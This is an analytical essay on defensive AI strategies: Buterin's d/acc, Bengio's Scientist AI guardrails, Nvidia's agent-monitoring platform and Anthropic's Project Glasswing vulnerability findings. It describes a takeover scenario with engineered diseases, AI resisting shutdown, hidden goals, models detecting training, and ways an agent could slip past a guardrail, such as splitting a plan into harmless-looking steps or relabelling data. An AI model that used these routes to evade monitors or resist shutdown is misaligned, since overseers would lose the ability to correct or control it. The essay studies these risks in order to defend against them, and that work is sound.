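Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of an older idea, differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. People usually invoke the older idea to argue for advancing technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds a much earlier precedent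 in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink and colleagues, focuses on the relative timing of technologies. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and its countermeasure in twelve. If faster progress brings both forward by three years, people are still unprotected for two years. Bringing only the countermeasure forward by two years closes the gap, and so does delaying only the dangerous technology by as much. The paper's precedent is low-emission technology, which governments have advanced ahead of more polluting alternatives. This precedent shows that governments can favour one technology over another, although defensive AI models are much harder to tell from offensive ones than solar panels are from coal plants.

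### What decides the offence-defence balance

New technology can create a new form of conflict, change how an existing one works, or let both sides invest more in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study the third of these in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and find that extra investment by both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their software example, a system has *N* unknown flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, at random and independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which make up a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the total. As long as neither side has found all the flaws, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws.

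With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more to exploit. Once the defender has found more than half, further progress helps the defender. Racing to build better AI may therefore make software secure in the end, as its advocates promise, but make it less secure for years first. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so nobody can say which row of the table describes the present.

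Garfinkel and Dafoe name conditions that together produce this pattern. Any point the defender fully covers must be safe, and the defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it is stopped at every point, and do real damage if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. A ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80% of them lets two through in an attack of ten missiles and 20 through in an attack of a hundred. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

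The software model also assumes that developers add no new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, even though repairs take time. If both sides find all ten flaws and the defender has repaired only five, the attacker can use the other five, twice the highest figure in the table. But two sides with similar AI tools may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

### How much protection stops an epidemic?

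Buterin gives his biological example in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Buterin thinks people could make such an attack much harder. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

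Suppose one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, which is within the usual range of estimates. With all three measures in place, that person infects 15/18, or about 0.83, people on average. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out.

But this requires everyone to have the protection. Suppose each measure reaches only 80% of the places or people it is meant for, independently of the others. Cleaner air then leaves 40% of transmission (the unprotected 20%, plus a quarter of the other 80%), early warning leaves 47%, and stronger immunity leaves 73%. Multiplying these gives about 14%, so each measles case infects about two others and the outbreak grows. On these assumptions, measles stops spreading only when coverage reaches about 97%. A disease with three initial infections per case, roughly like the original strain of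 Covid, stops spreading at about 52% coverage.

Partial coverage can therefore stop an epidemic, whereas a hacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. The calculation is optimistic, though, because unprotected people often live near one another and can keep an outbreak going among themselves. Buterin's three factors are rough guesses. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid diseases that ordinary tests recognise, so Buterin also wants sensors that can detect unknown viruses in the environment.

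### Both sides get the same models

General AI models can help both attackers and defenders. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find two of the ten flaws in a piece of software, and a new AI tool then raises the defender's total to eight. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws falls from 1.6 to 0.4. If the attacker gets the same tool, the number returns to 1.6 and the defender is no better off than before.

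Buterin admits that some technologies do not fit neatly into offence or defence, but says that these unclear cases do not discredit the principle. This answer is reasonable for most technologies but much weaker for frontier AI, which is the main subject of the dispute rather than a borderline case.

He gives a better answer in *My response to AI 2027*. If good bug-finding agents are openly available, developers can run them on every program before release, and attackers can look only for the bugs that remain. Searching first gives developers an advantage, but it does little for the old software that hospitals and factories already run. He concedes that a superintelligent bug finder available only to attackers would find many flaws in the short term, and that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. He is confident mainly about the systems that keep people alive, and he expects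 developers of less important software to use better tools to write more code instead of safer code.

### Defences with gaps

Defenders usually have to protect many places at once, while an attacker can choose the weakest. Buterin replies that defence need not be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a strong reason not to attack if there is a high chance that the attack will fail even partially. This argument is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but less so for a terrorist group or for an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway.

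*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that defensive technology will deter much. It also argues that there is no single balance to improve, because each combination of attacker, defender and goal has its own. In its example, a country builds walls that keep out two neighbours. One neighbour has contagious biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls remove that risk, which makes a biological attack more likely.

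Speeding up defence can also make states worse off before it helps them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to keep the peace and any wars they fight are big. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. A programme that reduced offence's advantage from very large to moderate could therefore harm both states.

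Neither argument is a reason against installing air filters in hospitals. The forum essay itself favours "careful defensive steering" alongside alliances and better political institutions. Buterin's biological measures also answer the essay's objection better than walls do, since air filters in one country do not make it safer for an attacker to start an epidemic in another. These measures are weakest where states might see a defence as preparation for an attack.

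### Attacks that arrive before the defence

Defences against some attacks may not be ready in time. Buterin says his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). He thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, complete victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. He does not work out either defence in detail.

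More broadly, Buterin objects that *AI 2027* gives the attacker miraculous technology but doesn't improve anyone else's. If the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This seems closer to the racing argument than the rest of his proposal, because the defenders also need very capable AI. But he wants that AI to be widely distributed rather than concentrated in one leader.

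A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* points out that people would depend for their defences on the best AIs, which in the scenario have formed a coalition. An AI that wanted a takeover to succeed could build bad filters, or none. Having more AI companies might not help much if they all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

Buterin acknowledges that his defence works only if the dominant AI does not control all local security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot talk people out of defending themselves. He also doubts that a balance among AIs would last by itself. In 2023 he described how one program's share of Ethereum's network fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because the community worked hard and deliberately coordinated to stop it from dominating. He told 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden leap that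 lets whoever discovers it find every further improvement first and take over everything.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave time to develop more defensive technology, according to *Shanzson AI 2027 timeline*. The hardware pause is meant to provide that time, but the bodies that hold the signatures would have to notice the danger and agree to use the pause before it was too late.

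### Who would monitor decentralised defences?

Air filters don't need to be monitored for unsanctioned actions, but other parts of Buterin's proposal do. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them, and warns them about scams and manipulation. The user is then the operator, and no provider sees what the system does. This protects privacy, but few users could tell whether a faulty or hacked assistant was misleading them.

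He also imagines a pipeline that immediately turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems. An error or security breach in the pipeline could harm a great many people, and checking each instruction would take some of the time the pipeline is supposed to save.

His main answer is verification. Open-source code lets outsiders inspect a tool, and hardware that people can check makes hidden tampering harder. Cryptographic proofs can show that a health sensor shares only the data it should. In *d/acc*, he pictures personal AIs checking such proofs for their users. These methods can establish that a device runs the program its maker published, but not that a trained model will behave well in a situation nobody tested. They also don't make anyone responsible for stepping in when the model behaves badly.

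Buterin considers making users, deployers and developers liable for the harm an AI causes, along with the owners of any equipment it hijacks. A hospital or data centre that expected to pay damages would have a good reason to monitor its systems. But courts act after the harm has occurred, and Buterin admits that liability does little about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

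The weekly signatures would let outside bodies intervene, but would not show them what any particular AI was doing. Because the scheme authorises all devices or none, those bodies could not stop one rogue defensive agent without stopping every other AI on industrial hardware, including other people's defences. The scheme also deliberately excludes consumer devices, where personal defensive AI would run. Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause temporary stopgaps, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

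## Bengio's defence laboratories and AI that watches AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that a network of laboratories develop defensive AI in secret. It would be used against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. This is almost the opposite of Buterin's approach, which favours defences that anyone can own and inspect.

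The laboratories' AI would be built for defence, but it could be as dangerous as the systems it opposed. Bengio later proposed Scientist AI, whose design itself is meant to make it defensive. It would have no goals of its own and would estimate whether another system's action is likely to cause harm. Both proposals rest on the racing argument's second premise, that only AI of comparable capability can stop dangerous AI. Scientist AI mainly tests the fifth premise, because a defence with no goals would add much less danger than a race to build more powerful agents.

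### A network of secret laboratories

Bengio supported regulation but did not expect it to stop every rogue AI, because some countries would have weak rules, companies and armies would cut corners to compete, and terrorists would ignore the rules. He imagined an attack by millions of computer viruses, coordinated in ways no human team could devise, and thought that defenders would need help from an AI smarter than people. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such an AI safely. Even a slightly misaligned system might try to preserve itself and resist being switched off.

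The laboratories would keep secret any advances in general capability, as well as their methods, which criminals or a rogue AI with internet access could otherwise design attacks around. Bengio expected rogue AI to come mostly from published research, so secrecy would help the laboratories stay ahead. This assumption looks weaker now, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from inside OpenAI. A laboratory can be ahead of all published research and still be behind a frontier company. Laboratories that have to outdo every possible rogue AI are also in a race, even if they don't want to dominate anyone.

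Bengio wanted laboratories in several democracies partly because one of those democracies might collapse. If that happened, or if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of comparable power. The laboratories would try different approaches and share their results with one another. But sharing more results would make their systems more likely to have the same flaws.

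The laboratories would be non-profit because investors would want them to win customers and hide discoveries from competitors. For example, an AI that cannot act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, because a government might use the technology against other countries or its own political opponents. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, pool computing power and some of the funding, and set rules and safety standards. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets standards for every country, including undemocratic ones. Bengio suggested a link to the United Nations so that a few rich countries would not keep all the power.

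To prevent the laboratories from misusing their power, Bengio relied on their independence, the balance between them, and rules against seeking military or economic dominance. He did not say who would inspect a laboratory or who could close one. This is a serious gap because the laboratories would work in secret, so journalists and outside scientists could not check whether they were keeping their promises. The national-security agencies that helped to deploy the defences would know more, but they would also have the most use for a weapon. Countries outside the group would have to trust a secret alliance that was trying to build the world's most capable AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's doubts about promises of peaceful use apply here too.

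### A predictor that can block an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* from the idea that a system is dangerous when it combines intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Their proposed Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals and little ability to act. One part proposes theories that explain its data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Simpler theories start with more weight, and each theory gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. This Bayesian approach lets the system consider many theories at once instead of trusting only the best one.

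Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail, a mechanism that checks an AI's output before it can affect anything. In the paper's design, the predictor works out the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of those meanings, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose a bank asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old backups. The bank's rule is "do not destroy records we need", and its threshold is 10%.

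1. The rule has two plausible meanings. It may cover only the records that staff still use, or it may also cover records that the law requires the bank to keep. The predictor gives the narrow meaning a probability of 70% and the broad one 30%.
2. The predictor has two theories about the folder. There is an 80% chance that it holds only duplicates, so that deleting it does no harm, and a 20% chance that it holds the only copies of some records the bank must keep. The risk of breaking the rule is therefore 20% under the broad meaning. Staff rarely use such old records, so the risk is only 2% under the narrow one.
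3. Anything that breaks the narrow rule also breaks the broad one, so the chance of breaking at least one of them is 20%. This is above the threshold, and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The decision depends on the method as well as the numbers. A system that used only its most likely theory would find no risk. A system that averaged over the two meanings would calculate 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4% and allow the deletion. If the agent then proposed moving the folder to cheaper storage, at a risk of 0.5%, the guardrail would allow it.

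The estimate may also be uncertain because the predictor had too little computing power to calculate it properly. Bengio and colleagues would then make the guardrail stricter. If the estimate were 8% but could reasonably be anything from 4% to 13%, a cautious guardrail would use 13% and block the action. It could also refer the case to a person.

However, a threshold for single actions does not limit the total harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, will cause about ten harmful events, even though each action is far below a 10% threshold. It could also split a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless. A guardrail therefore has to consider what the agent did earlier. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, its head of research and development,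 says that Scientist AI will analyse an agent's history as well as its current action.

The predictor's answers can also do harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. The surrounding software compares the 30% with the risk of harm without an answer, and withholds the prediction.

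The formal version compares the two risks in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 53%, and much more than a rise from 10% to 20%. This makes the guardrail sensitive to actions that raise a very low risk to a low one, and more lenient when the risk is already high.

### What LawZero has done so far

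Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to train the predictor and why the training should be safe.

They begin by relabelling the training data. If a flat-earth society publishes a claim about gravity, the dataset records that the society made the claim, and the predictor must estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The relabelling is meant to let the predictor explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate them. The paper lists requirements for the relabelling but does not provide a finished algorithm.

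Training must also ignore the consequences of the predictor's answers, a condition the paper calls "consequence-invariance". Developers may reward the predictor for matching a fixed set of data, but must not choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used the answers.

LawZero has published at least one experiment. Its researchers disturbed language models' internal activity while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence was affected. Models from three families could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use similar signals to recognise that it is in training. If so, its behaviour in training would be a poor guide to its behaviour later. The experiment does not test whether a predictor can stop a harmful agent.

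LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of systems such as Claude and Google's Gemini. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models.

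LawZero resembles one of the laboratories Bengio imagined in 2023. It is a non-profit, and Canada and Germany have promised it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. But LawZero is one organisation, not a network, and it publishes its central ideas. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised it for strengthening his country's "sovereign AI capacity". This aim is milder than military dominance, but it shows why Bengio worried that government money might come with national aims.

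### Can the predictor be wrong or manipulated?

An honest predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should bring its answers close to the best conclusions one could draw from the data, but those conclusions may be mistaken. If the data contain little about a new kind of attack, the predictor may honestly classify the attack as safe. It may also fail to find the right theory. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

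Bengio replies that the predictor can be cautious by spending longer on a difficult question, withholding its answer or leaving the decision to a person, and that its developers can make sure it considers every theory human scientists have proposed. These measures work well when the predictor can detect its own uncertainty, but they help much less when all its theories omit an important possibility.

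Manipulation is a different problem because the agent may be trying to make the guardrail fail. LawZero expects familiar tricks to work much less well, since the predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as evidence that someone had written those words. This is plausible for commands but less plausible for false evidence. For example, the bank's agent could rename its folder "duplicates". The predictor should treat the new name as the agent's claim, not as a fact, but it can discount that claim only if it has other information about the folder or a reason to distrust the agent.

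The 2026 safety case does not cover hostile questions or training data chosen to cause harm. The 2025 paper says more research is needed on whether the guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals, which is the kind of agent people most need it for.

### Can goals arise in training?

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. If developers rewarded it for being right in the long run, it might learn to make the world more predictable. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then makes the forecast come true by throwing the game.

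Consequence-invariance removes the reward for this behaviour. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot improve its score by changing events. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, so that the prediction cannot be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden goal needs a longer description than the same theory without one, which makes it less likely before any data is considered. Ten extra bits of description make it 1,024 times less likely.

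Training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident, so the safety case puts an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its chance of causing a particular serious harm, even behind its guardrail, is above a chosen threshold. The argument groups together predictors with roughly the same training score. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*.

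If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones up to a hundred times as common, at most one in 10,000 trained predictors will be dangerous. If training makes them up to 100,000 times as common, the limit is 10%. The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not measured either one.

They expect *R* to be small because a difficult plan would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and few possible patterns of error would do that. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harm. The argument is more convincing for a slow takeover than for a disaster that a single wrong answer could cause, and the paper's guarantee does not cover isolated honest mistakes.

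Critics can also point to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is that a model may have learned something that its answers do not reveal. In this design, the predictor lists the statements behind its more careful answers and gives each a probability, so that people can check the reasoning. Its inventors concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because some of what the network has learned may never appear in words. They reply that a hidden goal would still have to cause many coordinated errors, which training penalises. Bengio told *Fortune*, in an interview relayed by HotNews.ro, that he is now very confident that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals.

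### Can it keep up with the agents?

Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero wants to train its predictor from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up their drives. Meanwhile, companies keep improving agents that they can sell, so a guardrail that arrives two years late may only be as smart as agents that are no longer in use.

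Bengio and colleagues answer with "anytime preparedness". LawZero would work on quick and ambitious versions in parallel, so that it always has something to offer. The quick version adapts existing language models to estimate risks and explain them briefly. It could be ready much sooner, but it would inherit some of the faults that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. For the ambitious version, Bengio hopes to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to add to the Canadian and German money and pay for training on the scale of a frontier model.

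More computing power should also make the predictor both safer and more accurate, because its answers would move closer to those its data support. If so, the builders of Scientist AI would have less reason than the builders of agents to trade safety for speed. But they would still fall behind whenever a company released a more capable agent without waiting for a guardrail to match it.

Bengio still leaves some room for defensive agents. The 2025 paper says that people may one day need a safe, superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, since treaties cannot remove that danger completely. It suggests using Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely. This is close to the racing argument, except that the research has to come first. A predictor can reject actions only by agents connected to it, so it offers no protection against an agent whose owner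 never installed it.

### The commercial version

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and, if necessary, quarantining them. More than 100 other companies took part, according to Bomey and Sabin. This came soon after news that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, although the public had heard of only dozens. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have also introduced AI models for cybersecurity.

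Nvidia's platform has an advantage over Scientist AI because companies can use it with the agents they already have. It is also open source, so they can read the code. But its quarantine only limits the damage from an agent that has already started to misbehave, whereas LawZero wants to predict the harm and stop the action beforehand. The operator would normally run the platform, so it strengthens the overseer that already has the best view of the agent and the most interest in finishing the job.

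Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that people should hope AI safety is an engineering problem, because otherwise "it's not solvable". He added that companies would not keep advancing the technology if they did not think they could solve it. But their continued work is weak evidence that they think so, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams press on for fear of losing, even when they know the danger.

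The executives who say that more AI is the remedy have a better argument. Agents act too fast and in too many places for people to check everything, and it is hard to list in advance everything an agent must not do. One executive compared restricting an agent to keeping a teenager at home at night. Parents might forbid using the doors and windows, but they would hardly think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. A monitor that estimates harm might catch dangerous actions that a list of rules would miss, but only if it can predict them.

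Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology points out that running a security agent beside every working agent creates new demand for computing. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a reason to prefer more monitoring to fewer agents, though that doesn't make its platform ineffective. Bomey and Sabin also note that some security teams already struggle to choose between products, so the companies that most need help may be slow to adopt the platform.

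### Who watches the watching system?

If an agent needs a monitor because it might fail, the monitor may need one too, and so on without end. Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. In the hypothetical example in the table, each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and an action goes ahead only if every monitor allows it. The table compares monitors whose errors are independent with monitors that share a blind spot covering half of what each one misses.

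| Number of monitors | Harmful actions missed, independent errors | Harmful actions missed, shared blind spot | Harmless actions blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

If the monitors share a blind spot, the third catches almost nothing new but still interferes with ordinary work. This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy could guard the first when the stakes are high. The predictor is designed to give the same answer to the same question, so asking a copy to repeat the check achieves nothing. The copy is useful only if it is asked a different question, such as what will happen if people see the first predictor's answer. Even then, it has the same training and may have the same gaps. The safety case covers a single predictor and leaves the interaction of several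 to future research.

One way to end the regress is to put a simpler monitor at the top. A short program could stop the bank's agent from deleting more than a few files an hour, whatever the agent's reasons. Engineers can read such a program line by line, so it does not need a cleverer system to watch it. Bengio's view that the guardrail must match the agent's intelligence applies to monitors that judge whether a complicated action is harmful, but a monitor that only limits what the agent can do often does not need that intelligence. LawZero's design uses both kinds of monitor, since ordinary code that people can audit compares the predictor's estimate with the threshold. That code will enforce the estimate even when it is wrong, however, and a crude limit blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

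Two monitors are less likely to share blind spots if different people build them with different data and methods. Bengio's network of laboratories could have provided this variety, as long as the laboratories did not copy one another too closely. A guardrail adapted from the same language model as the agent provides much less variety.

Financial independence also matters, because a monitor's developer may hesitate to embarrass a company it depends on. In July 2026, Nvidia gave LawZero computing resources for its research (LawZero, 2026). The gift does not make LawZero's predictor technically similar to Nvidia's platform, but it would make criticising the platform awkward for LawZero.

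The last option is for people to keep authority over the final action, but they cannot approve everything. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail refers 1% of them to a person who spends five minutes on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. At 10%, the work would take ten people, who would probably start to approve requests without reading them. It makes more sense to reserve human approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

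People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no predictor can do. Be Giant describes LawZero's goal as returning control to those who use and deploy AI. If that means each operator chooses its own threshold, a bank whose requests keep being blocked could raise its limit from 10% to 30%. The predictor would still report a 20% risk, but the agent would now delete the backups. Only someone outside the bank with the power to refuse the change could prevent that, such as a regulator or one of the outside evaluators that AI companies have begun to let in.

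## Project Glasswing: the strongest model given to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, while LawZero was still working out its theory, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model.

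Mythos Preview is defensive only because of who uses it. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. Glasswing is also about as favourable as a test of the racing argument can be, since the defenders had the best tool first, plenty of money and a warning of what was coming. If a head start like this doesn't protect people, the argument's fourth premise is doubtful, however quickly anyone builds the next model.

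### Who received the model, and why the public did not

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Maintainers had repaired all of these before the announcement.

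Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests. A filter strict enough to stop criminals would also stop many of the people who repair software, since both must first find its flaws.

The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

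The partners will not stay ahead for long, so the plan depends on their repairing the serious flaws in old software before attackers get an equally good model. If they do, attackers will find much less to exploit. In April Anthropic hoped for a "durable advantage" for defenders, and by June it hoped for a permanent one. Buterin makes a similar case for bug-finding agents, but he wants everyone to have them, whereas Anthropic chose who would get its model first.

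Anthropic also called the new capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Glasswing's results are therefore evidence about the argument for racing as well as about software.

### Teaching agents to hack

Two months before the launch, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argued that defenders need AI that can attack. Tailoring an attack to one target used to take an expert a long time, according to the paper, so attackers chose a few valuable targets or used crude tools on thousands. An agent can adapt its attack to each target for very little money, so attacks are profitable even if few succeed.

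Suppose an attack earns $1,000 when it works, and it works on one target in 200. Each attempt then earns $5 on average. An attacker who pays an expert $500 per attempt would lose money, but one who runs an agent for $2 per attempt would make a profit. So a small clinic that was never worth an expert's time becomes worth attacking.

Zhuo and colleagues don't expect safeguards to prevent this, because attackers can download an open-weight model and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. They want defenders to build their own attacking agents, learn which flaws an attacker would exploit, and repair them. The strongest agents would work only in "cyber ranges", which are copies of real networks cut off from the internet, and every action would go into a log that nobody could secretly alter. Developers would then use the results to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws,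 and release only those agents.

The paper answers two objections fairly easily. It argues that unreliability need not stop criminals from adopting AI agents, since early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money, and that security plans should not depend on AI progress stalling. It concedes that keeping attacking agents in responsible hands is a significant unsolved problem, and favors strict access controls over relying on the model's own refusals.

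The case for attacking one's own software looks stronger since Mythos Preview. The plan for containing the attacking model is less convincing, because even the "defensive-only" agents would have dual-use skills. Glasswing does not follow the plan closely, since its partners use the attacking model itself on real software.

### What the model found in open-source software

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that in about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

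Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the rest were confirmed as high or critical at the same rate, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 such flaws.

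Anthropic also estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 were counted differently from the 1,094 and are not a subset of them. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a check, so Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, and 175 of these count towards the 530 only because the model rated them as serious. For the rest, Anthropic used the rating of the maintainer or the security firm where it had one. The 530 may therefore include flaws that the model had rated lower, which the 1,094 excludes. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity, which bring the total to 1,357, more than the 1,094.

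The repair rate for serious flaws was therefore 75 out of 530, or 14%. Dividing 75 by 6,202 gives 1.2%, but that total includes flaws that nobody had told the maintainers about. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* wrongly placed the 10,000 flaws in the 1,000 open-source projects and reported that only 97 had patches. The partners found the 10,000 flaws, whereas the 97 patches were for open-source flaws of every severity.

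Later figures also cover every severity, so they have to be compared with May totals that do the same. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* gives the May totals for outside review. Anthropic (2026) published the November totals on the same dashboard, and these include findings by other Claude models.

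| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers released 532 patches, or a little over three a day. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, but someone still has to review them to find out which.

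### Why repair became the limit

After a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and each user is protected only after installing it. Mythos Preview made flaws easy to find, which created far more work for the people who handle the later steps.

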